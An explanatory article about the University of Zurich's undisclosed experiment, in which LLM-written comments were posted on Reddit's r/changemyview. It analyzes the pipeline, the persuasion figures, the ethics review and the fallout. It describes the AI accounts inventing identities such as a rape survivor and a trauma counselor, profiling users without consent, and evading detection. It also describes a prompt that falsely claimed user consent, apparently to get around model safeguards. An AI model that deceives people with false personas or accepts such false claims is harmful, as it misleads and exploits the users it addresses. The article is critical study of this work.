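# The University of Zurich's unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview

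## How the experiment worked and what the AI comments said

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran an experiment on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without telling anyone there. They posted comments written by large language models, a type of AI, and let readers believe that people had written them. Many of the comments claimed invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counselor. The researchers told the forum's moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told the public on April 26. According to a draft of the results, the AI comments changed minds at three to six times the rate of human commenters. After protests from moderators, research ethicists and Reddit, the team decided not to publish.

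### The forum and its rules

r/changemyview, CMV for short, opened in January 2013 and had almost four million members by the time of the experiment. People go there to test an opinion. They state a view they hold, give their reasons and invite strangers to argue against it. Whoever starts a discussion in this way is its OP, or original poster. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, analyzed some 20,000 CMV discussions and describe what the forum asks of an OP: at least 500 characters of reasoning, an openness to being wrong, and timely answers to challengers. The rules that Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018) quote in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* set the limit at three hours.

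If a comment changes the OP's mind, the OP replies with a delta (the Greek letter or the typed command "!delta") and explains what changed and why. The rules ask for a delta whenever a view has shifted "in some way", even if it hasn't reversed. A bot confirms each delta and keeps a public ranking of who has earned the most. *Venire* (2024), a paper on software for forum moderators, describes the deltas as a point system. They are also convenient for anyone who studies persuasion, because the OP marks the particular comment that changed their view.

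A direct reply to the original post is a root-level comment. It must challenge some aspect of the OP's view, even a minor one, or ask a clarifying question. Replies further down may support the OP or argue with one another, and they can also earn deltas. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' extended abstract, gives the example of an OP who argued that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more than their colleagues. One user objected in a root-level comment that unequal pay would breed resentment between departments, and the OP gave the comment a delta. Another user dismissed the idea as free-market thinking in a second root-level comment. The OP rejected that criticism but gave a delta in the same branch after a further reply proposed higher pay for all teachers. Someone also defended the OP under the comment about resentment, which the rules would not have allowed at root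 level.

In *META*, its announcement of the experiment, the CMV Mod Team (2025) told members that the forum's rules also ban undisclosed AI-generated content and bots, and that every comment from the experiment's accounts violated Rule 5. (As quoted by Musi and colleagues, the fifth comment rule asked only for a meaningful contribution to the conversation.) Two CMV moderators had already raised concerns about AI before the experiment, in interviews for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), a study of how Reddit communities deal with AI-generated text. Their main worry was a loss of human connection. The Zurich researchers knew the AI rule and conceded in their message to the moderators that they had broken it.

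### From post to reply

The researchers used a live forum because they thought earlier studies lacked ecological validity, the degree to which a result carries over from an experiment to ordinary life. Several studies had already found that LLMs matched or beat people at persuasion, but under artificial conditions. Many relied on crowdworkers, who take part for money and know they are being observed. Crowdworkers may go along with an argument because agreeing seems to be the task, or ignore it because their answer has no consequences. On CMV, the researchers could reach people who had brought their own opinions and did not know they were in a study.

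The researchers' system ran a series of programs, with a human check near the end. The teacher-pay post, which the abstract also uses as an example, shows what happened at each step.

The oldest of the models had no information about events after December 2023, so the researchers first filtered out posts that required later knowledge. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which searched the web through Perplexity AI, to identify and discard these posts. An argument about teacher shortages and the use of tax money would pass easily, but many other posts probably did not. Logan MacGregor, a CMV moderator, told the podcast Community Signal that the experiment took place during the US election season, when members were posting about the candidates. The filter will have tilted the sample away from current news and towards perennial questions.

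The surviving posts went into a random draw between three conditions:

- **Generic:** the LLM saw only the title and text of the post.
- **Personalization:** the LLM also received a profile of the OP.
- **Community Aligned:** the reply came from a model that the researchers had fine-tuned, that is, trained further, on older CMV comments that had won deltas. The aim was to match the forum's style and unwritten norms.

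The researchers stratified the random assignment of posts to conditions, balancing the conditions within groups of similar posts. They grouped posts by topic, as predicted by a program called BERTopic, and by Flesch score, which measures how easy a text is to read. Without this step, one condition could by chance have received more than its share of topics on which people readily change their minds.

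The abstract doesn't specify which condition the teacher-pay post was assigned to. If it was Personalization, the longest process, another LLM read the OP's last 100 posts and comments and guessed five traits: gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The news site 404 Media printed the instructions for this step in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. They told the model to act as an expert investigator in online profiling and listed the possible answers for most of the traits, such as six age bands, or progressive, conservative and centrist for politics. "Unknown" was always an option. The instructions also listed clues, such as regional slang, local sports teams, non-English phrases and mentions of college or retirement. The abstract doesn't report how often the guesses were right, so Personalization means tailoring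 comments to guesses about the OP that may have been wrong.

The same instructions told the model that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. The users had done neither. In *do not worry about ethical implications*, an essay named after a phrase in these instructions, Munger interprets the claim of consent as a lie meant to get around the model's built-in safeguards, and it is hard to see what other purpose the claim served.

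The system then wrote 16 candidate replies to each post. In the Generic and Personalization conditions, it used a mix of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In the Community Aligned condition, it used only the fine-tuned GPT-4o, so that condition differed from Generic in both the extra training and the absence of the other two models.

An LLM acting as judge then ran the 16 drafts through a knockout tournament, comparing them in pairs and keeping the better of each pair until one remained after four rounds and 15 comparisons. In the researchers' diagram, the winning reply to the teacher-pay post opens by claiming that the plan would make the shortage worse. The tournament matters for any comparison with human commenters, because each AI comment that CMV members read was the judge's pick from 16 drafts, and few people write that many versions of a reply to a stranger.

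The abstract states that a researcher reviewed every generated comment so that nothing harmful or unethical was published. The plan that the team registered before the analysis is less strict. Munger quotes it as saying that the review would take place "before or shortly after" publication, so an OP could have read a comment before any researcher had. The reviewers were to delete comments that they found ethically problematic, and also any that would have exposed the experiment by mentioning that they were AI-generated. In both cases the team would drop the post from the study.

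Finally, a semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay. The delays followed a bell curve centered on 15 minutes, with a floor of 10 minutes and a ceiling of three hours. This made the accounts look less like machines and still put them near the front of the queue, which is a good place to be on CMV. In discussions that drew at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two to arrive were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. (The abstract reports that the results held up when the researchers controlled for timing.)

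By the end of the experiment, the accounts had posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The abstract, which the team wrote while it was still running, covers 1,061 posts.

It also reports that CMV users never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments, and it treats this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. The silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forum's Rule 3, as summarized in *MoMoE* (2025), forbids accusations of bad faith. Calling another member a bot comes close enough to that that the CMV Mod Team assured people they could discuss the fake accounts under its announcement without breaking the rule. MacGregor also told Community Signal that, before he became a moderator, he had identified one of the accounts as a bot but did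 not report it. He first thought it was part of a foreign government's misinformation campaign, but its comments didn't fit that theory.

By MacGregor's account, the researchers deployed about 31 accounts, and only 13 got through Reddit's filters. A Reddit spokesperson told the trade publication Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Members saw comments only from the accounts that got through, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a typical AI account would avoid detection.

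### The invented identities

According to the moderators' announcement, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a counselor who treats abuse survivors, a Black critic of Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital, among others. Reporters found more personas in the comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and used the job to argue that men and women shouldn't be set against each other. The Decoder describes one that claimed experience as a surrogate mother and opposed a ban on paid surrogacy, and others that posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans.

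In these examples the biography is part of the argument. An OP can check a statistic or challenge an inference, but can't verify that an anonymous stranger has worked in a shelter, and questioning it would be rude at best and, on CMV, possibly a breach of Rule 3. The comment in the voice of an abuse survivor, which appeared in February 2025 under a post about sexual violence against men, gave the speaker's age at the time, the offender's age and a remark about how the law has changed since. Such details usually make testimony believable. A moderator told Retraction Watch, for *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), that the accounts had also violated Reddit's sitewide rule against impersonating people in a misleading manner.

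All of this passed the researchers' check for harmful content, as did some of the accounts' more extreme positions. One account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, according to The Decoder, and the moderators' list includes a comment that blamed members of a religious group for hundreds of deaths. CMV permits extreme views, and human users post them too, but the abstract presents the review as a safeguard, and the comments that passed it suggest a very permissive standard.

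### A count of the comments

The moderators chose their examples to show the worst, so the list cannot tell anyone how common the invented identities were. A better source is the archive of AI comments that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed 1,532 of these comments, with a median length of 226 words. They had an LLM, Llama 3.3 70B, read each comment on its own and attach labels according to written definitions. Their main counts:

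| Label | What it covers | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity adoption | First-person claim to a demographic, professional or experiential identity | 657 | 42.9% |
| Identity targeting | Reference to the other person's race, politics, age, job and so on | 707 | 46.1% |
| Experiential authority | Appeal to personal experience | 991 | 64.7% |
| External authority | Appeal to laws, research or other outside sources | 1,146 | 74.8% |
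| Credentials | Appeal to formal training or expertise | 59 | 3.9% |
| Negative alignment | Disagreement, correction, reframing of premises | 1,429 | 93.3% |
| Positive alignment | Concession or partial agreement | 1,112 | 72.6% |

A language model has no job, ethnicity or past, so any comment that fits the definition of identity adoption makes a false claim. If the labels are roughly right, more than four in ten comments made such a claim. Appeals to personal experience were even more common, and those are also false where the comment really makes them. The personal-experience label may be somewhat loose, though, because two of the example comments that Jaidka and Ahmed print, one about school detention and one about the life skills of a 25-year-old, contain no first-person claim in the part reproduced. The models mostly claimed to have lived through things, and comparatively few comments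 invented qualifications.

The Decoder suggests that the invented identities belonged to the Personalization condition, but they probably appeared in other conditions too. The archive does not record which condition or model produced each comment, so nobody can check directly. If the random draw split the posts into rough thirds, however, Personalization accounts for about 33% of the comments, while 42.9% of all comments adopt an identity. Some comments from other conditions must then have claimed one, even if every personalized comment did. The abstract's description of Personalization also mentions only the OP's traits, not giving the model a persona. A likelier explanation, at least for the Community Aligned replies, is that human comments that win deltas often contain real personal stories, and a model trained on them learns to write similar stories without having had the experiences.

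The 46.1% figure for identity targeting needs more caution, because it seems to be the share of comments that named some social group. The label's definition covers references to characteristics of the person the comment addresses, but the published examples do not fit it. One comment counts as targeting because it mentions teenagers, and another because it mentions American tourists and Europeans, in discussions that were about those groups. The figure therefore does not show how often the accounts used what they had inferred about an OP to tailor their comments.

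Disagreement appeared in 93.3% of the comments mostly because CMV requires root-level comments to challenge the OP's view. The overlap with concession is more telling. The two shares add up to 165.9%, so at least 65.9% of the comments both conceded something and disagreed. Textbooks on rhetoric recommend this, but Musi and colleagues found that concessions were almost equally likely in CMV arguments that won a delta and in those that did not. The labels for outside sources show only that a comment invoked a study or a law, not that the study exists or supports the point.

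Jaidka and Ahmed also had the model look for eight cognitive biases, patterns of reasoning that substitute a vivid case or a stereotype for evidence. The most common, found in 43.8% of comments, was the availability heuristic, which here meant using a striking example as proof that something happens often. They list confirmation bias among the especially prevalent biases, although it ranks fifth of the eight in their counts, at 24.4%.

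These bias labels got the most thorough human validation. Two annotators reviewed 400 cases and agreed with the model about 95% of the time. The annotators could see the labels they were correcting, which tends to raise agreement, and Jaidka and Ahmed had used the same 400 cases to improve their definitions, so they call the accuracy an upper bound. They checked the identity labels on 100 comments and found no systematic errors. They relied on an earlier validation of the same coding scheme on similar material for the alignment and authority labels.

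Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the AI accounts reversed the usual human pattern on CMV, with far more appeals to authority, more disagreement, and a preference for outside sources over experience. Their figures for human comments come from two earlier studies, both co-authored by Jaidka, that used other CMV comments. Most of those comments made no claim to authority, and agreement and disagreement were about equally common. The gap in authority claims is wide enough that some of it is probably real. The gap in disagreement could simply reflect a different mix of root-level comments and later replies, since only root-level comments have to challenge the OP. Jaidka and Ahmed themselves say that the AI comments still need to be compared with what human commenters wrote in the same threads.

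## What the persuasion figures show

Almost everything public about the results comes from the researchers' abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* Retraction Watch hosts a copy that it downloaded before the original on Google Drive went private. The abstract gives the persuasive rate of each condition (the share of comments that received a delta) and ranks the AI conditions against individual CMV users.

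| Group | Persuasive rate | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 98th | 96th |
| Community Aligned | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 88th | 75th |
| Human baseline | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 | | |

The claim that AI did "three to six times" better comes from dividing its rounded rates by the rounded baseline of 0.03. The bar chart in the abstract gives one more decimal place (0.180, 0.168 and 0.090 for AI, and 0.027 for the baseline), and with those figures the ratios run from 3.3 to 6.7.

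The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions, so any difference between two of them is due to either the conditions or chance. They did not assign any posts to human commenters, so the "three to six times" figure comes from an observational comparison between the best of 16 drafts and every root-level comment that people wrote.

### Tailoring made no detectable difference

The moderators objected strongly to the profiling of original posters, and The Decoder reported the results under the heading "Personalized AI showed the highest persuasive power". The personalized AI had the highest raw rate, 1.2 percentage points above Generic.

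The abstract doesn't give the size of each group, but 478 posts split evenly makes about 159 per condition, and groups of that size reproduce the published intervals. Personalization then won about 29 deltas and Generic about 27, so the whole advantage comes to two deltas. The 95% interval for the difference is

$$0.012 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.180 \times 0.820}{159}+\frac{0.168 \times 0.832}{159}} \approx 0.012 \pm 0.083$$

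or roughly −7 to +9.5 percentage points. Tailoring could have helped a fair amount, done nothing or backfired. With groups this small, the experiment had a good chance (80%) of detecting only a difference of about 12 points. For a difference of 1.2 points it would have needed more than 15,000 posts per condition.

The researchers tested one weak form of personalization, using guesses about five broad traits, so this doesn't show that personalization is useless in general. The Generic prompt already contained at least 500 characters of the OP's own reasoning, which is probably more useful to someone writing a rebuttal than the OP's age bracket.

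Community Aligned did worse than Generic by 7.8 points, with an interval of about 0.5 to 15 on the same assumption. The interval only just excludes zero, and this is one of three possible pairings, so the gap could easily be chance. If it is real, its cause is unclear, because Community Aligned and Generic used different mixes of models. The CMV Mod Team complained that the researchers had used several models for different parts of the study. That complaint applies to this comparison, but it matters less for Personalization against Generic, which used the same mix.

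### The comparison with human commenters

The human baseline is generous in one respect, because it credits a root-level comment with a delta if the OP awarded one anywhere in the replies beneath it. The rejected comment about free-market thinking in the teacher-pay discussion therefore counts as a success. The AI accounts hardly ever continued an argument after their first comment. Jaidka and Ahmed count 1,532 comments by these accounts in 1,515 threads, so at most 17 could have been second attempts.

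In other respects the baseline is very easy to beat. It includes clarifying questions, hasty one-liners and comments that arrived after the OP had stopped reading. Deltas are also scarce however good the arguments are. In the older data that Tan and colleagues analyzed, an average discussion drew 54 replies, and OPs who gave any deltas gave 1.5 on average. Most comments on CMV earn no delta, including many good ones, so the average is a poor measure of what a capable person can do with some effort.

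*Can AI Change Your View?* addresses part of this by controlling for timing and reporting that the results were consistent across topics and readability levels. The timing control is valuable because timing is the most obvious rival explanation, but the abstract gives no adjusted rates, so a reader can't tell how much the gap shrank. Neither check deals with effort or selection. A fairer test would have compared the AI comments with human comments of similar length, posted at a similar time under the same posts.

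The researchers' best answer is to compare against individual users, which excludes casual visitors. They took everyone who had posted at least 30 comments on CMV in the year before the experiment and calculated each person's persuasive rate. Experts were those who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The percentile is the share of these people whose rate fell below the condition's average. The researchers add that the rankings held when they varied both thresholds, and that the forum's overall rate in the earlier year did not differ significantly from the rate during the experiment (p = 0.10).

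Most people on CMV win few deltas, if any, so a high rank among all users is less impressive than it sounds. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) found that 91.3% of users in a filtered set of older CMV discussions had received none. That set includes people who posted only once, so the share among regulars will be lower. The ranking among experts is more meaningful, but the experiment's abstract describes them only as a "small subset", without giving a number. Its chart puts the three conditions at 75.4%, 96.5% and 98.2% among experts. If those are simple percentile ranks, the smallest group that could produce all three is 57 people. In a group of that size, one expert would have beaten Personalization and two would have beaten Generic.

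It also isn't clear whether the individual rates cover only root-level comments or everything a person wrote. This could matter a lot for experts, who presumably spend more time in long exchanges. Tan and colleagues found that challengers who went past five rounds with an OP had virtually no chance of a delta. Counting each of those replies as a separate failure would lower the rates of the experts the AI reportedly outperformed.

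The abstract also describes the AI comments as "surpassing all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness" and relates the percentiles to thresholds for existential risk from AI. The ranking does not establish either point, because it only compares the AI comments with those of debaters on one forum who did not know they were competing.

Outside critics raised the possibility that AI was also behind some of the accounts treated as human. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out that the comparison assumes nobody else on the forum was using AI to sharpen their arguments. If some were, and it helped them, the true human rate is lower than 2.7% and the gap is larger. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, suggest that the models may have been persuading other models. Neither possibility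 can be tested with what the researchers released, and there is no particular reason to think that AI-run original posters were common enough to produce a gap this size.

The moderators also argued that the research "demonstrates nothing new". Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the general finding fits laboratory results, in which AI is more persuasive than most people. That makes the direction of the Zurich result believable, but it doesn't support the size of the effect, which was supposed to be the field experiment's contribution.

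### The missing posts

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the persuasion rates come from only 478 of them. The researchers discarded the other 583 (55%) because those posts had since been deleted. This exclusion is a bigger problem than any in the previous section.

Assuming equal groups again, the three rates imply about 70 deltas, or 14.6% of the 478 posts. If every discarded post was a failure, the AI rate falls to 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, which is about 2.4 times the human baseline. The rates by condition become roughly 8.1% for Personalization, 7.6% for Generic and 4.0% for Community Aligned. All are below the 9% that placed Community Aligned at the 88th and 75th percentiles, so the claim to the 99th percentile would no longer hold.

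CMV's rules give some reason to think that persuasion failed in most of the discarded posts. Tan and colleagues report that moderators enforce the rule requiring OPs to answer challengers promptly. The paper doesn't specify the penalty, but removing the post is the obvious one. OPs who never return to the thread or refuse to change their minds award no deltas. If moderators removed such posts and the researchers then dropped them from the data, the sample lost its least persuadable people.

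The 6.6% is only a minimum for the AI rate on those 1,061 posts, since some OPs may have given a delta and deleted the post later. It is not a minimum for the ratio between the AI and human rates, because it is unclear from the abstract whether the human baseline includes comments on deleted posts. If the researchers excluded those comments there too, 14.6% and 2.7% are comparable and the original ratio holds. That would not be unusual, since Tan and colleagues left out discussions whose OP had deleted their account. If the baseline includes comments on deleted posts, the fair ratio is much closer to 2.4.

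The losses could also affect the randomized comparisons, because posts disappeared after the AI had replied to them. If one condition led more annoyed OPs to delete their posts, the remaining posts would make that condition look more persuasive than it was. Researchers normally report losses by condition for this reason. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) did so for four experiments that each lost 5% or less of their participants after treatment, and it calculated how much uneven losses could have changed the headline results. The Zurich abstract does not break down its 55% loss by condition.

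### Counts that do not match

After the experiment became public, the researchers wrote on Reddit that their comments had earned 137 deltas and over 20,000 upvotes, according to 404 Media. The Decoder counts 1,783 comments, which gives a rate of about one delta for every 13 comments, or 7.7%.

The archive that Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed has 251 fewer comments. If it still contains every comment that won a delta, the rate is 8.9%. The published sources don't explain the difference. The researchers may have deleted some comments during their own review, or the archive may be incomplete. It covers 33 accounts, while Alpert and Adams report that the researchers disclosed 34. Jaidka and Ahmed also list five subreddits in the data, although the abstract describes an experiment on one. The accounts may have posted elsewhere to look like ordinary users.

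Jaidka and Ahmed cite public totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account. That range must describe only some of the 33 accounts, because 33 accounts with at least six deltas each would have collected at least 198, well over the total of 137. Thirteen accounts were still active when the moderators published their list. They probably won nearly all the deltas, since 137 shared among 13 is an average of 10.5, which falls within the cited range.

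Reddit hid the comments of many of the other accounts, so users couldn't see them or be persuaded by them. If many of the 1,783 comments were hidden, 7.7% understates how often the visible ones won a delta. Even so, roughly 8% or 9% seems a more realistic estimate of how often the experiment's comments won a delta than the 17% and 18% that most of the coverage repeated.

### What a delta measures

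A delta can mark a small change of view. In the teacher-pay discussion, the OP gave the first delta and thanked the commenter for pointing out factors the OP had ignored, but nothing in the excerpt suggests that the OP gave up the proposal. The researchers would count this delta as a success, the same as a complete reversal.

*Change My View?* (2026), a paper on predicting persuasion in CMV discussions, describes the delta as an idiosyncratic yes-or-no signal from one person that almost certainly understates smaller shifts in belief. An OP may become less certain and never say so. But a delta is also a public gesture on a forum that requires its members to be open-minded, and some OPs probably award one out of politeness to a thoughtful commenter.

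Nobody asked the OPs a week later what they believed. Experiments that survey their participants can measure the size of a change in views. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), for example, reported a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. A delta can't be converted into such a unit. Human commenters' deltas are just as imprecise, so the imprecision alone doesn't create a gap between AI and humans. But it makes "received a delta" a safer description of the result than "changed someone's mind".

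The invented identities are a worse problem for interpreting the figures. More than four in ten comments claimed one, and the researchers did not randomize which comments did. When an OP gave a delta to a supposed abuse survivor, the reason might have been the argument, the testimony or both. The Generic condition did well without a profile of the OP, but it can't separate these effects because its models could also invent identities.

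Comparing the delta rates of comments with and without an invented identity wouldn't settle it either, since models are more likely to claim personal experience on some topics than on others, and OPs may also be easier to persuade on those topics. The researchers would have needed another condition in which the same models had to argue without claiming an identity. Some unknown part of the AI's lead over humans comes from inventing a relevant life story for every post, which a dishonest person could also do, while human commenters mostly have to rely on their own experiences.

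### Whether anyone noticed

The abstract draws its lesson from the silence of CMV's users but omits the shadow bans on the researchers' accounts. According to Ho (2025) in The Washington Post, the researchers said that 21 of their 34 accounts were shadow-banned within the first two weeks. A shadow ban hides an account's comments from everyone else, usually without notice to the owner. The figure fits Reddit's statement to Research Live that it had already caught most of the accounts.

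So the researchers and Reddit may both be right, since users could hardly be suspicious of comments they never saw. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote that the company had detected many of the fake accounts and, 404 Media reported, that it had not known about the experiment. These statements can also both be true, because a filter can flag an account for odd behavior without anyone learning who runs it or that a language model writes its comments.

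Alpert and Adams ask why the remaining 13 accounts stayed up, and Reddit has not given a clear answer. Those 13 support the researchers' warning better than the 21 that Reddit hid, because they argued with strangers under false biographies for months and earned deltas. A less scrupulous operator could also have replaced the other 21 as fast as Reddit hid them.

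## Disclosure, ethics review and the withdrawal of the results

### What the committee reviewed

The researchers told CMV's moderators that the University of Zurich had approved the experiment, but the ethics committee had done something more limited. In April 2024 it gave its opinion on a project about using AI to reduce political polarization. The project consisted of four studies, and only one of them involved AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. (The Atlantic puts the committee's notice of the study a year later. That is probably a slip, since the university gave several other outlets the 2024 date.)

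The committee called the bot study "exceptionally challenging". A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants "as much as possible" and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee's advice was not binding, and The Atlantic reports that it has no power to reject a study.

The advice to inform participants "as much as possible" is ambiguous. Someone who believes that any warning would spoil the experiment could take it to mean informing them afterwards, and the researchers later wrote that the committee had "acknowledged that prior consent was impractical". The advice about platform rules is much clearer, because CMV bans undisclosed AI comments. The team could have complied only by labeling its comments, running the experiment elsewhere or getting an exemption from the moderators,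 who say they would have refused. The committee had in effect advised against the experiment that took place, yet the team wrote in *Can AI Change Your View?* that the committee had approved it.

The team's message to the moderators made the approval sound even stronger by attributing it to an "Institutional Review Board". This is the American term for a committee that can stop a study, a power Zurich's committee did not have.

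The committee also probably did not assess the experiment in its final form. The researchers told the moderators about a provision for group applications, which lets a team apply before it has settled the details of each study. This is reasonable if the team returns to the committee once the details are clear, but the CMV Mod Team says the researchers switched from the "values based arguments" the committee had authorized to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments" without consulting it. The moderators are the only source for the switch, but the university's description of the project, which mentions "value-based political discourse", fits their account. If they are right, the committee probably never considered the profiling of OPs.

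The research team had given the models permission to invent identities. In *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, Trott reproduces part of the instructions from the team's preregistration. They prohibited "deception and lying about facts and real events", then told the model "you are allowed to make up a persona". Trott points out that the second instruction contradicts the first, and reports that the models received it in each case, which would explain why the false biographies were not confined to one condition. A committee that had read this prompt could have anticipated personas such as the abuse survivor and the trauma counselor. The university has not said whether its committee saw it.

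### From the first notice to the apology

The researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data. They apologized for breaking the rule against AI comments and supplied a draft of the results and a list of their accounts. They also wanted to explain the experiment to the forum's members. A moderator who goes by LucidLeviathan told The Atlantic that the team was "rather surprised" by the negative reaction. The moderators asked the researchers to apologize and not to publish, but they refused.

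The moderators then filed a complaint with the university. They asked it to advise against publication, review how the study was approved, apologize publicly and oversee AI experiments on people more strictly. They also wanted a rule that researchers must get moderators' permission before they run studies in which they interact with a forum's users.

The chair of the ethics committee replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that the committee would in future coordinate with communities before such experiments. The chair granted none of the moderators' requests about publication. The committee had no legal authority to prevent it, and the university considered suppression "not proportionate to the importance of the insights". The lack of authority was a weak excuse, because the moderators had also asked for advice against publication, which the committee could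 give.

The moderators had kept the matter from members while they waited for this reply. On Saturday, April 26, they published their announcement, with a list of the 13 accounts still active. They locked the accounts' comments but left them up so people could read them in context. The researchers responded on Reddit under the name LLMResearchTeam. According to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, they acknowledged an unwanted intrusion and apologized for "any disruption", but maintained that the potential findings substantially outweighed the risks.

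In a post on Monday evening, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned the accounts and was contacting the university and the team with "formal legal demands". He has not said publicly what the demands were. Reddit also removed the AI comments and, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025), increased its efforts to verify that users are human.

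By Tuesday, the team had decided not to publish, the university confirmed to Retraction Watch (*AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*, 2025). The university told other outlets that the researchers had made this decision themselves. The university had not ordered it, but the researchers were under heavy pressure. Reddit was threatening legal action, and one researcher wrote to Giovanni Spitale, who studies AI disinformation at the same university, that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

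In a later, fuller apology, the researchers told CMV's members that they had acted in good faith, offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and regretted "the discomfort that the study may have caused", as Research Live reports. They also said that they had permanently stopped using the dataset.

### Who was responsible

The university later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards, and that no Zurich researchers or students took part while it ran. In its view, the researchers were therefore responsible for the experiment.

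This is hard to reconcile with how the university acted in the spring. Its committee investigated the complaint, gave an opinion on whether the results should be published, and issued a formal warning, which is an odd measure to take against someone who had left months earlier. The university also told 404 Media that, for privacy reasons, it could not name "the department where the research took place", which implies that the research took place in one of its departments. The team was still citing Zurich's approval in March 2025.

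The university's later account may still be accurate about employment dates. If so, there is a different problem, because the experiment went ahead outside the institution where a committee had given its opinion on the project. The university has not said whether anyone reviewed the plan again after the lead researcher left. If nobody did, the experiment ran for four months without any institution overseeing it, and people on CMV had less protection than calling the study "approved" implied.

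The confusion also delayed the Zurich data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski. She told Swissinfo that before deciding whom to investigate, she had to establish whether the university or individual researchers had conducted the study. She was concerned about possible violations of data protection law, especially the apparent profiling of Reddit users, but had not opened a formal inquiry.

The university promised to investigate the incident in detail and to review its assessment processes. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of its findings, the outcome of Reddit's legal demands, or any formal data protection inquiry.

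### Whether the researchers could do without consent

Some studies can ethically go ahead without informed consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says that as a member of an ethics committee, she would check that the study is low-risk, that no other method is available, and that the knowledge gained justifies waiving consent. The researchers must also inform the participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. For research inside a community, she would also require permission from whoever is in charge of the community.

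Hurst uses "low risk" to mean the sort of risk people face in daily life. The university judged the risks minimal, and the researchers wrote that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", which is difficult to defend given the comment about killing people with severe disabilities. Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study from the low-risk category, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. But people sometimes do share them on CMV. An OP who raises sexual violence might well hear from a real survivor, and reading an invented story is no more upsetting than reading a true one. The additional risk is mainly that people later find out that the survivor never existed and that researchers had arranged the encounter.

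Logan MacGregor, the CMV moderator, said that the experiment left him feeling violated. Retraction Watch reported that Casey Fiesler, who studies ethics and online communities at the University of Colorado, took the reactions under the announcement as evidence of harm and rejected the description "low risk". The reactions show that people were hurt, but not how many OPs were hurt or how badly. Nobody surveyed the OPs, so the researchers had no better evidence for their claim that the bot "did little harm".

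Ho, in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that the researchers also defended their output of 10 to 15 posts a day as negligible beside the subreddit's daily average of 7,000. That share, about 0.2%, is a fair answer to the fear that they flooded the forum, but it doesn't address the deception of an original poster who confided in an invented person.

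The researchers' best argument is that they chose "an ethical scenario, where people ask for arguments against views they hold". CMV users can't complain about meeting disagreement, and the case against the researchers would be far stronger if the same accounts had tried to persuade members of a grief support group. But OPs had asked for arguments under rules that excluded undisclosed AI, on a forum the moderators describe as "a decidedly human space". Those rules also required OPs to answer their challengers promptly, so the deception took up their time and effort. Nor did OPs agree to receive false testimony by asking for counterarguments. Human users can also lie on an anonymous forum, but that doesn't give researchers permission to do it systematically.

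It is even harder to argue that OPs had invited the profiling. The researchers said they had used only broad sociodemographic attributes and a two-step process that protected privacy. The Decoder notes that this does not fully match the preregistration, under which the model was to use personal information to make its arguments more persuasive. "Broad" is also a questionable description of a list that includes ethnicity and political orientation. An OP's old comments were public, but few people who post about their hometown or job expect a stranger to compile those details to change their mind. The researchers seem to have recognized this problem, since they told the profiling model that the users had consented.

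The researchers did not ask members for consent. They wrote that "an unaware setting was necessary" because real manipulators do not announce themselves. They have a point, since members who knew that AI accounts were active would have read every comment with more suspicion. Even Trott, who considers the study unethical, concedes that a realistic version with informed consent would be very difficult to run.

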